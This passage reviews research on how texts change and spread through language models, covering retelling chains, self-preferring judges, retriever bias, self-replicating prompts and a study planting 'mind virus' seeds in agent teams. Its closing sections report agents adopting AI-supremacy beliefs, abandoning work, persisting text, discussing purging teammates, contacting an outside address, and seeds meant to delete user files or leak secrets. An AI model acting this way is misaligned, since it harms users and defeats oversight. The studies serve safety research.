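Zhu and Griffiths treat GPT-4 as a sampler, and Ren and colleagues treat the same model as a maximiser. In the backup example, this is the difference between 0.8 and 0.5. The temperature setting doesn't settle which description is right, because it controls how the model chooses each token, not how it chooses a hypothesis. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains* (2025) uses the estimation of proportions as a case study and looks for ways to tell random from deterministic decisions in a model.

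A model's prior also changes with its prompt, so "what the model expects" has to mean what it expects under a given instruction. Ren and colleagues build this into their mathematics by making the model's beliefs conditional on the instruction. This fits the retelling experiments, where the strength of attraction depended on the instruction. If the only evidence for a prior is where the chain ended up, saying that the chain moved toward the prior is circular. The prior needs a separate measurement, such as Zhu and Griffiths' new judgements about genes. For text, the theory suggests a fairly direct one. Griffiths and Kalish proved that the data in a chain of samplers converge too, to what a learner would produce after picking a hypothesis from the prior. A long chain of retellings should then end in text that resembles what the model writes under a similar instruction with no source text.

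The proof requires every learner to have the same prior, but agents on the open web run on different models. Suppose agents with a prior of 0.8 for the padded style alternate with agents with a prior of 0.5. The probability of padding then settles at 0.71 after each agent of the first kind and 0.64 after each agent of the second. Neither value matches either prior, and their average is slightly above the priors' midpoint of 0.65, so averaging is as unreliable here as it was for the retelling chains that mixed two models.

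Nobody has shown that language models follow Bayes' rule when they read a prompt. Zhu and Griffiths call this the key assumption of their method and want more research on it. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested iterated-learning predictions by training models on their own output. Their paper, *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, describes the link with iterated learning as a structural correspondence rather than a mathematical equivalence. Some evidence suggests that the drift doesn't depend on exact Bayesian reasoning. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes a simulation by Carcassi, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik with 300 generations of ten small neural networks. Individual networks learned monotone quantifiers such as "at least three", which stay true when more things are added, more easily than ones like "an even number of". The chains started from random meanings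 and ended up with monotone ones. I expect the same general tendency in language models, but it is much less certain that the outcome would match the prior exactly.

### Drift without selection

Every agent in the backup chain has exactly one successor, so there is no selection. The padded style still rises from 0 to 80%, only through biased transformation, because agents tend to infer it from ambiguous evidence.

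Griffiths and Kalish extended the result to a large population in which each learner learns from a randomly chosen member. Their equation gives each language a fitness, which determines how many new learners its speakers teach. When all the fitnesses are equal, there is no selection, and the population converges to the same distribution as the single chain. They warn that unequal fitnesses could easily break the link with the prior.

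*Shaping Shared Languages* (2025) argues that models' output is slowly shaped to be "optimised for model preferences, not for humans". This can happen without any competition between texts, although the word "optimised" may suggest that the best-adapted ones outcompete the rest. An attractor is therefore not evidence of selection, though it doesn't rule selection out. If plain agents in the backup example taught twice as many successors as padded ones, the padded style would settle at about 60% instead of 80%, so it would still be more common despite strong selection against it.

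## Which kinds of content survive retelling

Whether a summary keeps a detail may depend on what the detail is about. Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) were the first to test this with a language model, in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*. They registered their predictions in advance, then gave ChatGPT stories from five earlier experiments in which people had passed on some kinds of content better than others.

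### Five experiments with ChatGPT

The model was the 9 January 2023 version of ChatGPT, which OpenAI has since retired. In four of the experiments, the researchers prompted it to "summarize this story making sure to make it shorter" and allowed it to omit information. ChatGPT then summarised its own summary, and then summarised the result. The researchers ran five of these three-step chains per story. They scored each summary by counting how many of the story's individual statements it kept, whatever the wording. An independent coder who didn't know the predictions scored the summaries again, and agreement was generally high.

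Each result below is the share of one kind of statement that survived minus the share of another kind, so 0.10 means ten percentage points. All the differences were statistically significant.

The first story was about a couple giving a dinner for the man's boss. ChatGPT kept slightly more of the details that fit gender stereotypes, such as the woman getting her hair done, than of those that don't, such as the man arranging flowers (a difference of 0.058). In the second story, about a young woman's flight, it kept more negative events, such as sitting next to a man with a nasty cold, than positive ones, such as a move to business class (a difference of 0.117). The second story also had ambiguous details, such as a young man taking an old woman's bag, either to help her or to rob her. ChatGPT mostly resolved these negatively, as people had done.

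The third text had four paragraphs about a student called Nancy, covering forest fires in her state, her search for directions to a swimming pool, a lecture she missed because she overslept, and her affair with a married professor. ChatGPT kept far more of the two social paragraphs (the directions and the affair) than of the other two (0.321), largely because of the affair. People, by contrast, had remembered ordinary social information as well as gossip.

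In the fourth experiment, ChatGPT selected statements instead of summarising. It read a report on a product, such as a hair dye, and chose the seven of eight statements that were most important to tell a friend who wanted to buy it. It then chose six of those seven, and so on down to three. Two of the eight statements described threats, such as severe allergic reactions, two were negative but not threatening, and four were neutral. Threats had an advantage of 0.523, and negative statements beat neutral ones by 0.070. The advantage for threats is about as large as it could be, because an average of five statements remained at each step. If two of them were always the threats, the other six statements shared three places and each survived about half the time.

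The fifth experiment used two invented creation myths. ChatGPT kept more of the social, negative and biologically counterintuitive statements (a man's chin hairs turn into spiders) than of the other kinds (0.076). The test pooled these three kinds, so it provides little evidence about counterintuitive biology alone. Content type was also a weak predictor of what people remembered. In *Prestige and content biases together shape the cultural transmission of narratives* (Berl and colleagues, 2021), the source of the myths, all the factors the researchers had planned to test together explained only about 11% of the variation in recall.

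In the human chains with the dinner story, details that broke the stereotype survived better at first, and stereotypical details did better only later. ChatGPT favoured the stereotypical details from the first summary. It made most of its changes in that step, so a single summary was enough to show its biases.

ChatGPT's summaries of a given story also varied little between chains. Five chains are therefore good evidence that it would treat the same story the same way again, but much weaker evidence that it would favour gossip or bad news in a different story.

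### Training data and other explanations

Acerbi and Stubbersfield argue that a language model's biases can only come from its training material. People have long kept and spread gossip, threats and bad news, so such content is common on the web, and a model trained on the web reflects the same preferences. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* takes the ChatGPT results as a sign that the biases found in laboratories also exist in real-world culture.

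Training has to be part of any explanation, because an untrained model can't summarise anything. But training could have had at least two different effects. ChatGPT might favour gossip because gossip is common in its training data, or it might have learned from human summaries to keep whatever the plot depends on. If the second explanation is right and a story's plot depends on a forest fire, ChatGPT would keep the fire in its summary and might well leave out an affair.

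The stories can't separate these possibilities. The affair is the most dramatic part of the Nancy text, and it comes last. In the human experiment, people retold each of the four paragraphs in a separate chain, so they never had to cut one to make room for another. In the flight story, four of the eight positive statements describe a feeling, a comfortable seat or supportive parents, while most of the eight negative ones describe mishaps. A summariser that simply kept events and dropped feelings would show some negativity bias.

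List order may have affected the results of the product experiment. Acerbi and Stubbersfield print the threats first, then the negative statements, then the neutral ones, and they mention shuffling the list only for the human participants. A model that always kept the top of the list would also have kept every threat. But it would have favoured negative statements over neutral ones by 0.60, and the actual difference was 0.070, so position is unlikely to be the main reason the threats survived. The request itself is a simpler explanation, because a person who is asked what a friend should know before buying a hair dye would mention severe allergic reactions first.

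Acerbi and Stubbersfield did not vary the wording of their summarising prompt. They thought the prompt alone was unlikely to produce the biases, but acknowledged that small changes in wording could affect the output. ChatGPT's familiarity with the stories is harder to rule out as an explanation. The original experiments were published between 2000 and 2021, so ChatGPT may have seen the stories in training, perhaps together with papers reporting which details people remembered.

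A better way to test salience is to use pairs of short stories that differ in only one detail, as Acerbi did in his experiments on retelling with people. Both stories in one pair described an outbreak of disease in a hospital, but only one gave contaminated feces as the cause. Because the rest of the story stays the same, a difference in survival is much easier to attribute to that detail.

### People and models with the same story

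Acerbi and Stubbersfield compared ChatGPT with published results from people, who had received different instructions. Breithaupt, Otenen and colleagues (2024), in *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story*, made a closer comparison by giving ChatGPT the same stories and instructions as people. Crowd workers had written the 116 short stories to be happy or sad to different degrees. Three people in turn had retold each story, and the researchers used a different account for each of ChatGPT's retellings.

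ChatGPT cut the stories sharply in its first retelling and changed little after that. People shortened them more gradually, and 55–60% of the words and concepts in each human retelling were new. In one story, a lonely man bores his neighbours with politics while his wife is away looking after a grandchild. All three of ChatGPT's versions kept the lonely man, the absent wife and the neighbours who decline to talk. The human versions ended with a wife who preferred to be with her grandson because she and her husband fought over politics.

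Breithaupt and colleagues describe the human changes as ongoing creativity. Memory probably explains some of them too, because people had to retell the story on a new page without looking back, while ChatGPT had the whole text in its prompt. People's retellings had proportionally more verbs, adverbs and pronouns than ChatGPT's, and about twice as many negations. ChatGPT's had more nouns and adjectives, which suggests that it focused more on people and things and less on what happened. Readers' ratings of the stories' emotion stayed very stable in both kinds of chain, even though the human versions had changed so much.

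Later work on co-writing between humans and models supports this. *Humans Introduce, Models Elaborate* (2026) reports that the preceding text accounted for 52.8% of the information in the models' turns but only 30.2% in the humans' turns. When Li and colleagues put one human planner at the start of a chain of AI writers and revisers, the stories became more varied, and the extra variety lasted through all the later AI stages. An unusual idea can therefore survive several models, at least when they are asked to develop it rather than shorten it.

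### Names, numbers and hedges

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) tracked each fact in a text as Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash retold it. They prompted the model at every hop to "share the important parts of this information with the next AI agent", and ran 100 chains of 100 hops for each text. They wrote the texts themselves, so the model is unlikely to have known them. Other telephone-game experiments, such as those in *Exploring Prosocial Irrationality for LLM Agents* (2024) and *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), scored each message's overall similarity to the original, which can't reveal which facts disappeared.

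One text was a 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate its libraries, with 26 marked facts. On average, the text shrank to around 50 words and about nine facts survived, with most of the loss in the first 20 hops. The city's name, Riverside, survived in every chain. The cost of $4.7 million and quantities such as the number of libraries usually survived too. The city council survived in half the chains, and the dates and the 6–3 vote survived in about a third. Percentages, quotations, durations, claims and hedges mostly disappeared within a few hops.

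So whether a detail is a number doesn't determine whether it survives. The $4.7 million is what the article is about, while the 62% of residents who support the plan appear near the end. Position may have helped the city, the cost and the three libraries survive, since all are in the opening sentence. But the two-year duration is also in that sentence, and it disappeared quickly. With one article and only one place name, the experiment can't show that place names generally survive. The results fit better with a model that keeps the main event and drops the supporting evidence.

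Claims disappeared from this article as fast as hedges did, although Ghafouri and Ferrara worry that losing hedges turns tentative claims into firm ones. When they varied the certainty of a text about artificial sweeteners, heavily hedged versions became more assertive, but very assertive versions became less so. People who read the final texts from the various chains found them more credible and polished than the originals but learned fewer facts from them.

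### Arguments and emotions

Some differences in survival appear only when pieces of content share a text. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote four arguments about allowing apartment buildings in neighbourhoods of single-family homes, and four about letting a controversial speaker appear at a university. Half were strong, meaning of a kind that earlier research had found persuasive, and half were weak. When all four arguments on an issue were retold together, 25% of the strong arguments' content survived, compared with 14% for the weak ones. When each argument was retold alone, the gap was only 4 percentage points for housing, and for the speaker it slightly favoured the weak arguments. The environmental argument for apartments kept 34% of its content when retold alone and 14% when retold with the others. Averaged over all eight arguments, however, the difference between how much the weak and strong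 ones lost was not statistically reliable. Whether an argument was for or against the proposal made almost no difference.

Ghafouri and Ferrara's results for emotion partly conflict with the negativity bias in ChatGPT. They wrote five versions of a post about leaving a job and moving to Seattle, each expressing a different emotion. After 100 hops, another model still classified 96% of the anxious posts as anxious, 94% of the angry ones as angry and 89% of the joyful ones as joyful. Only 32% of the hopeful posts were still classified as hopeful, and most of the others were classified as joyful. Only 4% of the disgusted posts were still classified as disgusted, and most were classified as hopeful. The classifier had to choose one of the five emotions, with no neutral option, so some of these posts may be only faintly hopeful.

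The angry posts also became less negative, while the joyful ones stayed very positive. This is compatible with Acerbi and Stubbersfield's result, because they measured which events survived in a story that mixed good and bad ones, and a model could keep the broken seatbelt but describe it more mildly. The loss of disgust looks like a clearer difference from people, who retell disgusting details better than mild ones. However, those details were events in a story, while the disgust here was moral condemnation of an employer.

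Changing the intended audience can change whether a text's emotional tone survives, with little effect on how many facts do. At the end of each chain, Ghafouri and Ferrara told the same model to share the text with a human reader. This cut the share of anxious posts that still read as anxious from 96% to 27%, and the share of angry posts that still read as angry from 94% to 59%. Most of the changed posts now read as hopeful. The same instruction hardly affected the number of facts left in the library article.

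### Features tested so far

Neither Acerbi and Stubbersfield nor Ghafouri and Ferrara moved the same detail around a text, repeated it, or replaced it with a more concrete or abstract version. Their results therefore don't separate the effects of position, repetition and concreteness from those of content. In the table, "retired" marks features whose only evidence comes from early versions of ChatGPT that are no longer in use.

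| Feature | Effect on survival | Evidence | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits gender stereotypes | Slightly better (+0.058) | One story; Acerbi and Stubbersfield | ChatGPT (retired) |
| Negative events | Better (+0.117) | One story; Acerbi and Stubbersfield | ChatGPT (retired) |
| Social content, mainly gossip | Better (+0.321) | One text, with the gossip last; Acerbi and Stubbersfield | ChatGPT (retired) |
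| Threats | Much better (+0.523) | Choice from a list; Acerbi and Stubbersfield | ChatGPT (retired) |
| Counterintuitive biology | Better when pooled with social and negative content (+0.076) | Two myths; Acerbi and Stubbersfield | ChatGPT (retired) |
| Happy or sad tone | Stable over three retellings | 116 stories; Breithaupt and colleagues | ChatGPT (retired) |
| Main place, cost and quantities | Better | One article; Ghafouri and Ferrara | Gemini 3.0 Flash |
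| Percentages, quotations, durations, hedges | Worse | One article; Ghafouri and Ferrara | Gemini 3.0 Flash |
| Persuasive arguments | Better when arguments share a text | Two issues; Ghafouri and Ferrara | Gemini 3.0 Flash |
| Anger, anxiety and joy | Better than hope or disgust | One post in five versions; Ghafouri and Ferrara | Gemini 3.0 Flash |

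## How models choose between competing texts

When a model summarises two incident reports, it changes both but may keep parts of each. If it can forward only one, it passes on nothing from the other. Models make similar choices when they judge answers, rank search results and recommend products. Researchers have found that some models in each of these roles choose model-written text more often than its content seems to justify.

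### Judges that favour their own answers

Developers often have a language model judge other models' answers, because this is much easier to scale than human judging. They use the verdicts to compute benchmark scores and to build reward models that guide another model's training. A developer could also use such scores to decide which web pages enter a training set, so a judge's preferences can affect other models through both rewards and training data. A judge shows self-preference when it rates its own output above text that people consider equally good.

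Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 2,000 news articles. Each article came with a human-written summary, and each model wrote another. Each model then chose the better of two unlabeled summaries, its own and one by a person or another model. In a separate test, it had to identify which summary it had written.

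All three models favoured their own summaries, most strongly over the human ones. Some of the evidence for this doesn't depend on human ratings. If GPT-4 preferred its own summaries to GPT-3.5's with an average confidence of 70%, and GPT-3.5 judged by the same standard, GPT-3.5 would prefer its own with a confidence of 30%. But for every pair of models, the two models' average confidence in their own summaries added up to more than 100%. This would also happen if each model had its own idea of a good summary and wrote accordingly, so it doesn't show that the models recognise their own work.

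The order of the summaries also mattered a lot. When their order was reversed, GPT-4 changed its choice 25% of the time, GPT-3.5 58% and Llama 2 89%. Panickssery and colleagues averaged over both orders to cancel this out, but Llama 2 mostly chose by position. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) lists length and sentiment among the other features that sway judges.

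To test whether recognition causes the preference, Panickssery and colleagues changed how well the models recognised their own work. GPT-4 could already distinguish its summaries from the others with 73.5% accuracy, although it almost always denied having written a summary when shown only one. After fine-tuning (further training) on 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 exceeded 90%. Self-preference rose linearly with self-recognition across the fine-tuned models, including those trained on unrelated tasks such as counting vowels.

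Panickssery and colleagues also labelled the summaries with their sources. On one of the two news collections, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 favoured whichever summary carried their own name, even when the labels were wrong. The labels made no clear difference on the other collection, and they made none for Llama 2. The researchers consider this evidence that recognition contributes to self-preference, but acknowledge that the correlation doesn't prove it. They also cite earlier experiments on other tasks in which GPT-4 showed less self-preference than GPT-3.5 and was worse at recognising its own text.

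Results with newer judges are mixed. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) reports some self-preference in every multimodal model it tested, relatively strong in Gemini 2.5 Pro and low in GPT-4o. Nine of the 12 scores for how one Qwen-based model treated another were also favourable, so judges may favour related models too. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, used three frontier models to grade answers that included their own, and found no strong tendency for them to fail answers from their own family less often. The difference may come from the tasks, since whether an answer is safe for a child is a fairly specific question, while choosing the better of two adequate summaries is largely a matter of style.

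### Search results and rewritten passages

Search engines determine which texts a person or an agent sees. Older, lexical ones match the words of the query to the words of each passage. Neural retrievers convert the query and each passage into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and rank passages by how well the numbers match.

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, built a search collection by pairing each of 5,183 scientific abstracts and 109,739 Wikipedia passages with a rewrite by Llama 2. The model never saw the search queries, so it couldn't tailor the rewrites to them. The researchers and their colleagues then compared 50 pairs from each source without knowing which version was the original. They judged the two versions equally relevant to the query in 100% of the abstract pairs and 98% of the Wikipedia pairs, and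 equally well written in 86% and 90%.

When both versions were in the same index, the neural retrievers tended to rank the rewritten one higher, which Dai and colleagues call source bias. On the scientific abstracts, a retriever called TAS-B put a relevant human passage first for 20% of queries and a relevant rewritten one first for 32%. Yet when it searched each version separately, it did slightly better on the human passages (53% against 51%), so rewriting helped the abstracts only when they competed with the originals.

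Many search systems use a second model to reorder the first results, and the bias was larger at that stage. One such model, monoT5, ranked the human version first for 20% of queries and the rewritten version first for 40%. BM25, a standard lexical method, favored the human version, ranking it first for 27% of queries and the rewritten version first for 21%. That preference disappeared when ChatGPT did the rewriting, and *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) also reports that the preferences of lexical methods vary.

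### Where retrievers get the preference

One proposed cause is perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. It is the exponential of the average negative log probability of the tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log pᵢ)

Here n is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gives to token i. If every token has a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10; if each has a probability of 1/2, it is 2. Models tend to choose probable tokens, so their text usually has low perplexity. Dai and colleagues suggested that neural retrievers process such text more easily because they are built on language models. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Perplexity Trap*. They had a model rewrite documents at different temperatures, compared the documents' perplexity with the scores retrievers gave them, and concluded that retrievers overrate documents with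 low perplexity.

Two studies from 2026 suggest that perplexity is a minor part of the explanation. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, reproduced the original result but noticed that all the neural retrievers had been fine-tuned on MS MARCO, a large collection of queries paired with passages that annotators had marked as relevant. Before this fine-tuning, the retriever Contriever favoured the human abstracts by 28% to 23%. Afterwards it favoured the rewritten ones by 31% to 24%. Another retriever, E5, started out strongly favouring the rewritten abstracts but the human Wikipedia passages. If retrievers favoured model-written text merely because they are built on language models, the preference should have been there before the fine-tuning.

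Xion and Nejdl also measured perplexity with the retrievers themselves, after adding back the component that predicts words. The results matched relevance about as often as chance would. When they fine-tuned retrievers on model-written passages, the bias towards model-written text became pronounced. So if search companies train retrievers on a web that contains more and more of this text, the retrievers could come to favour it more strongly.

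*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 retrievers on 14 datasets. The five whose training relied on relevance labels favoured model-written passages on every dataset, though not always by a statistically significant margin. The other eight had mixed preferences. Model-written passages were often shorter, but the five retrievers still favoured them after the researchers made them longer than the human-written ones.

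Retrievers seem to learn this preference by accident from the relevance labels. In MS MARCO, the passages marked relevant tend to have lower perplexity and slightly more specific vocabulary than the rest. Model-written passages differ from human ones in the same two ways, so a retriever that learns to reward the style of relevant passages will also reward the style of model-written ones. But across 57.6 million pairs of queries and documents, the magnitude of the correlation between perplexity and a retriever's score was at most 0.033, so perplexity alone accounts for at most about a thousandth of the variation in scores. The retrievers must therefore learn mostly other features from the labels.

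Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned three of the mixed retrievers on MS MARCO. They describe a consistent shift toward model-written text, but their results are less uniform. They use a scale from −1 (only model-written passages in the top five) to 1 (only human-written ones). Contriever's score fell from 0.280 to 0.012 on MS MARCO, but rose from −0.273 to −0.004 on the HotpotQA dataset, a shift toward human text. Fine-tuning seems to have moved the retrievers toward a similar, usually mild preference for model-written text, whatever they favoured before.

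### Recommending an item from its description

In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested whether the wording of an item's description affects whether a model recommends it. They collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had five models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B, write their own. For products, the models worked from the title and a list of features that GPT-4 had extracted from the human advertisement. For papers, the models used the rest of the text to write an abstract about as long as the original. A model then saw both descriptions and had to recommend one item. Thirteen people, six for each kind of item, were given the same choices without knowing who had written the descriptions.

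| Item | Description by | People who chose the model's version | Models that chose the model's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Paper | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Film | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Product | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
| Paper | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Film | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

Laurito and colleagues use the human choices to separate bias from quality. If GPT-4's descriptions were simply better, people should choose them about as often as models do, but for products they clearly didn't. For papers and films, people also leaned toward GPT-4's versions, so some of the models' preference may reflect better writing. The comparison is limited because the human sample is very small and models might notice useful details that people skim over. The film summaries are the weakest test, since the models wrote them from only the title and year and may have included different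 parts of the plot.

Position bias probably hides some of the models' preference for model-written descriptions. GPT-4, for example, chose the first film in 73% of its comparisons. Laurito and colleagues showed every pair in both orders, so a model that always picked the first item would choose the model-written description exactly half the time. A weaker position bias also pulls the result toward 50%.

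The first version of the study, *AI-AI Bias* (2024), used a partly different set of models and helps to rule out two explanations. The first is that the models' advertisements were more boastful. GPT-4 chose GPT-4's descriptions 88% of the time when the writer was prompted to make the product attractive to buyers, and 87% of the time when it was not. The second is that models recognise their own writing. Mixtral-8x22B chose GPT-4's descriptions at least 95% of the time, more often than GPT-4 did, so a model can strongly favour model-written text that it did not write. This suggests a shared style. Laurito and colleagues add that the models might instead be reacting to something in the human texts, such as signs that the writer belongs to a disadvantaged group.

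All the models in both versions date from 2023 or 2024, so the exact percentages may not apply to current ones. If the preference persists, Laurito and colleagues expect a "gate tax", the cost of having a good model rewrite whatever another model will evaluate. Hiring is an obvious case because, as Xu, Li and Jiang point out in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, applicants increasingly use models to refine their résumés, while models also take part in the decisions. If every applicant had the same model polish their résumé, though, the preference would no longer give any of them an advantage.

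### Feeding answers back into the index

In these experiments each choice happened once. *Spiral of Silence* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) instead simulated repeated rounds in which models answered questions from search results and their answers were added to the search index. The researchers took 200 questions from each of four question-answering datasets and started with an index of human-written documents. Five models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, first answered every question without searching, and the researchers added these answers to the index. In each later round, the models read the top search results and wrote new answers, which were also added. The researchers deleted phrases that would show that a model had written the text.

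The first batch of answers immediately made up 81–86% of the top five results with one neural retriever, BGE, and 20–58% with BM25, depending on the dataset. After ten rounds, on every dataset, less than 10% of the top 50 results were human-written. The top five results also became more similar in wording, until the similarity levelled off.

The models' answers remained about as accurate as before, but the search results got worse. On two of the datasets, the share of questions with a correct answer in the top five results fell by about a fifth between the first round and the last. By then the results had also polarised, with the top five almost always containing the correct answer for questions the models got right and almost never for questions they got wrong. A human document with the right answer might still be in the index, but copies of the models' mistake ranked above it.

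Source bias is only one possible reason for this. Five new answers per question in each round add up to about 50 after ten rounds, enough to fill the entire top 50. The models also wrote each answer for the exact question that the search engine would receive next, so the answers were relevant. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this relevance may explain the high rankings. Adding the same number of human-written answers in every round would be a useful control. If older documents disappeared just as quickly, the simulation's result would mainly be an effect of volume.

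In the simulation, unlike in a simple transmission chain, a document near the top of the results can influence several new answers while one at the bottom influences none. But Chen and colleagues tracked whether a text came from a person or a model, and all fluent, relevant model answers share any advantage of being written by a model. Suppose two agents each write a smooth report on the failed backup, one blaming the disk and the other the network. A preference for model-like style would rank both above an engineer's rough notes but give neither an advantage over the other. To find selection for a particular text, researchers would have to follow individual answers through the rounds and check whether some influenced more later answers than equally fluent ones did because of their content.

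## Texts that get models to copy them

A self-copying text could spread without any judge or search engine favouring it. In *Self-Replicating Prompts for Large Language Models*, Stenzel, Zorn and colleagues (2024) looked for such texts without planting any. They took the idea from artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in computers. Researchers in that field had let random snippets of a simple formal language operate on one another many times, and snippets that copied themselves appeared and took over. Stenzel and colleagues replaced the snippets with ordinary text and had language models process it.

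### Loops that end in repetition

In a set-up called a monologue, a model replies to a text, and its reply becomes the next prompt. The model answers each message as if a user had sent it. Unlike in the retelling experiments, it isn't told to rephrase or continue the text.

Stenzel and colleagues counted a text as self-replicating only if at least four identical copies appeared at equal intervals. In the sequence A, B, A, B, A, B, A, for example, A passes because it appears four times, two steps apart. They ran each of three small models 15 times. Qwen, with 0.5 billion weights, reached a repeating state after a median of 13 steps, and TinyDolphin, with 1.1 billion, after 21. Mistral, with 7 billion, took 191 steps on average. It often repeated a text a few times and then broke the pattern, because the random numbers used to pick tokens changed at every step.

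They suggest that late repetition may be a sign of a more advanced model. But the three models also differ in their training data, and the test treats any change of wording as a new text. In one Mistral run, the content had probably stopped changing well before the wording did, since messages 119 to 121 all urged ethical collaboration on AI and differed mainly in word choices such as "essential" or "vital".

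The phrases that the two smaller models settled on were mostly polite. TinyDolphin, given a random string of letters and numbers, replied that it didn't understand and asked for more context. After that it mostly thanked itself for its previous message and offered more help. Qwen kept asking for details of the task. This is probably because developers train chatbots to treat incoming messages as requests, and an offer of help contains no request, so the most probable reply is another offer. Most texts aren't stable in this way because the reply is usually a different kind of text, such as an answer to a question.

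A fixed point is a text that a model reproduces unchanged when given it as input. Stenzel and colleagues say that some patterns establish themselves "by urging other agents to repeat them", but the offers of help don't urge anyone to repeat anything. In a monologue, the model also has no other messages to choose from. An agent with ten messages in its inbox would probably ignore "Let me know if you need anything else" and forward the one about the failed backup. *From Text to Life* (2024) distinguishes system-level self-replication, where a system copies itself as a computer virus does, from pattern-level self-replication, where a system copies some of its outputs. The polite phrases meet the pattern-level definition, but that doesn't show whether they would spread at the expense of other texts.

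The second set-up, the soup, does allow that. Several models share a small pool of texts. At each step, the software picks one text at random, gives it to a randomly chosen model along with one or more others, and replaces the picked text with the model's reply. If the reply resembles an accompanying text more than it resembles the text it replaces, the accompanying text has gained a copy and the replaced text has lost its place in the pool.

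With five texts and the two smaller models, the pool converged on near-copies that differed by about two characters. TinyDolphin always put a space at the start, while Qwen removed the space at the end and added a line break. When Mistral joined and the starting texts were in several languages, the pool soon became entirely English. This is a case of biased transformation, because TinyDolphin answered in English regardless of the input language.

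One soup started with three texts from the Declaration of Human Rights and ended with the models discussing faulty CSS, the code that controls how web pages look. In the last steps that Stenzel and colleagues print, a sentence about a wrong CSS property replaces the text in another slot of the pool. This is consistent with one text spreading by displacing another, but it is a single event, and a model that sees CSS in its prompt might well comment on it anyway. Stenzel and colleagues acknowledge that their populations were very small and leave the comparison with earlier evolution experiments to future work.

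### A coding team with one planted belief

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) planted texts and measured how far they spread. The researchers worked at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, or in its fellowship programme. They define a mind virus as an idea or goal that causes an agent to pass it on after adopting it. The agents had to pass the text on themselves in ordinary messages, whereas in earlier studies shared memory had often stored and copied it automatically.

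In the first experiment, six agents worked as a team on a programming project for 30 turns each. Five of them took tasks from a shared queue, edited shared files, sent each other messages and kept their own notes. The sixth had the seed in its opening instructions and could only send messages. It could message every teammate in one layout but only one in the other, which could then message the rest, so in that layout the seed needed at least two hops to reach the whole team.

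Each seed carried one of four beliefs. Two were benign (concern for whales and concern for the welfare of AI systems), and two were harmful (the supremacy of one country, with versions for China, the United States and Germany, and the supremacy of AI over humans).

At the end, the software notified the five agents that it was about to erase their context and gave them one more turn to write in their memory files. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then scored each file from 0 to 3, and only a 3 counted as adoption. An agent that retold a story about whales scored 1. A 3 required more, such as making new arguments for protecting whales or building a tool to help them. The experiment therefore measured whether agents took up the belief, so faithfully relaying the message would not have counted.

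Papadopoulos and colleagues chose the memory file as their measure because others, such as judging the whole transcript, were noisy. They also think agents are more likely to record their real goals there. But an agent that has received messages about whales for 30 turns might write about whales only to record what happened. The agents' actions are better evidence of their goals. In one team running on Claude Haiku 4.5, the agents wrote code for translating whale calls and planned to contact whale researchers, though they had no access to email.

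The researchers found it hard to predict which wordings would spread, so they had another model, Kimi K2.5, write variations on existing seeds. They tested the variations on agents, kept the ones that spread best and repeated the process. The experiments can therefore show that such texts exist, but not how often they would arise without this selection.

The benign beliefs spread in every model tested, except that DeepSeek V3.2 didn't write the AI welfare belief into its memory, apparently because it lacked the skill. The AI supremacy belief spread in DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not in Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. This difference could come partly from the breeding, because the researchers bred the final harmful seeds on Gemini 3 Flash alone. But they did so only after every attempt to breed harmful seeds on Claude Haiku 4.5 had failed, so that model's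 resistance seems real.

In one Gemini team that took up AI supremacy, agents stopped their assigned work, wrote manifestos into shared files and changed settings so that the text would persist. In teams with harmful seeds, agents often discussed isolating or "purging" teammates who hadn't joined. More serious actions were rare, but in one of 20 trials, an agent sent commands to a network address outside the project.

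Few agents adopted the beliefs when the seed needed two hops to reach them. In the fully connected team, the first agent did much of the persuading itself and could keep sending reminders. A text can't spread across a large network this way, because each new agent has to pass it on after the first one is no longer involved.

### A chain of agents with erased memory

In the second experiment, agents met in pairs, had ten turns each to exchange messages or use their tools, and then lost all memory of the conversation except what they had saved in their files. The set-up imitated OpenClaw, a popular program for running autonomous agents. Each agent had a memory file, which it could choose to open, and a start-up file of standing instructions, which the software put into its prompt at the start of every session. The agent could edit both.

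At each hop, the researchers ran a fixed number of meetings between agents that carried the seed and new ones that didn't. If two out of ten new agents became carriers, each met five new agents at the next hop. The researchers used the share of new agents that became carriers to estimate p, the probability that one meeting passes the seed on.

Besides beliefs, the researchers tested four seeds that asked for an action, ranging from leaving an advertisement in a text file to deleting a user's files. Another model read each new agent's files and judged whether they reflected the seed and would probably lead the agent to pass it on when it next woke. After breeding, all four seeds spread at a fairly steady rate, apart from a small drop at the second hop. A fifth seed, designed to leak secrets, never spread on Claude Haiku 4.5 but had some success on Gemini 3 Flash.

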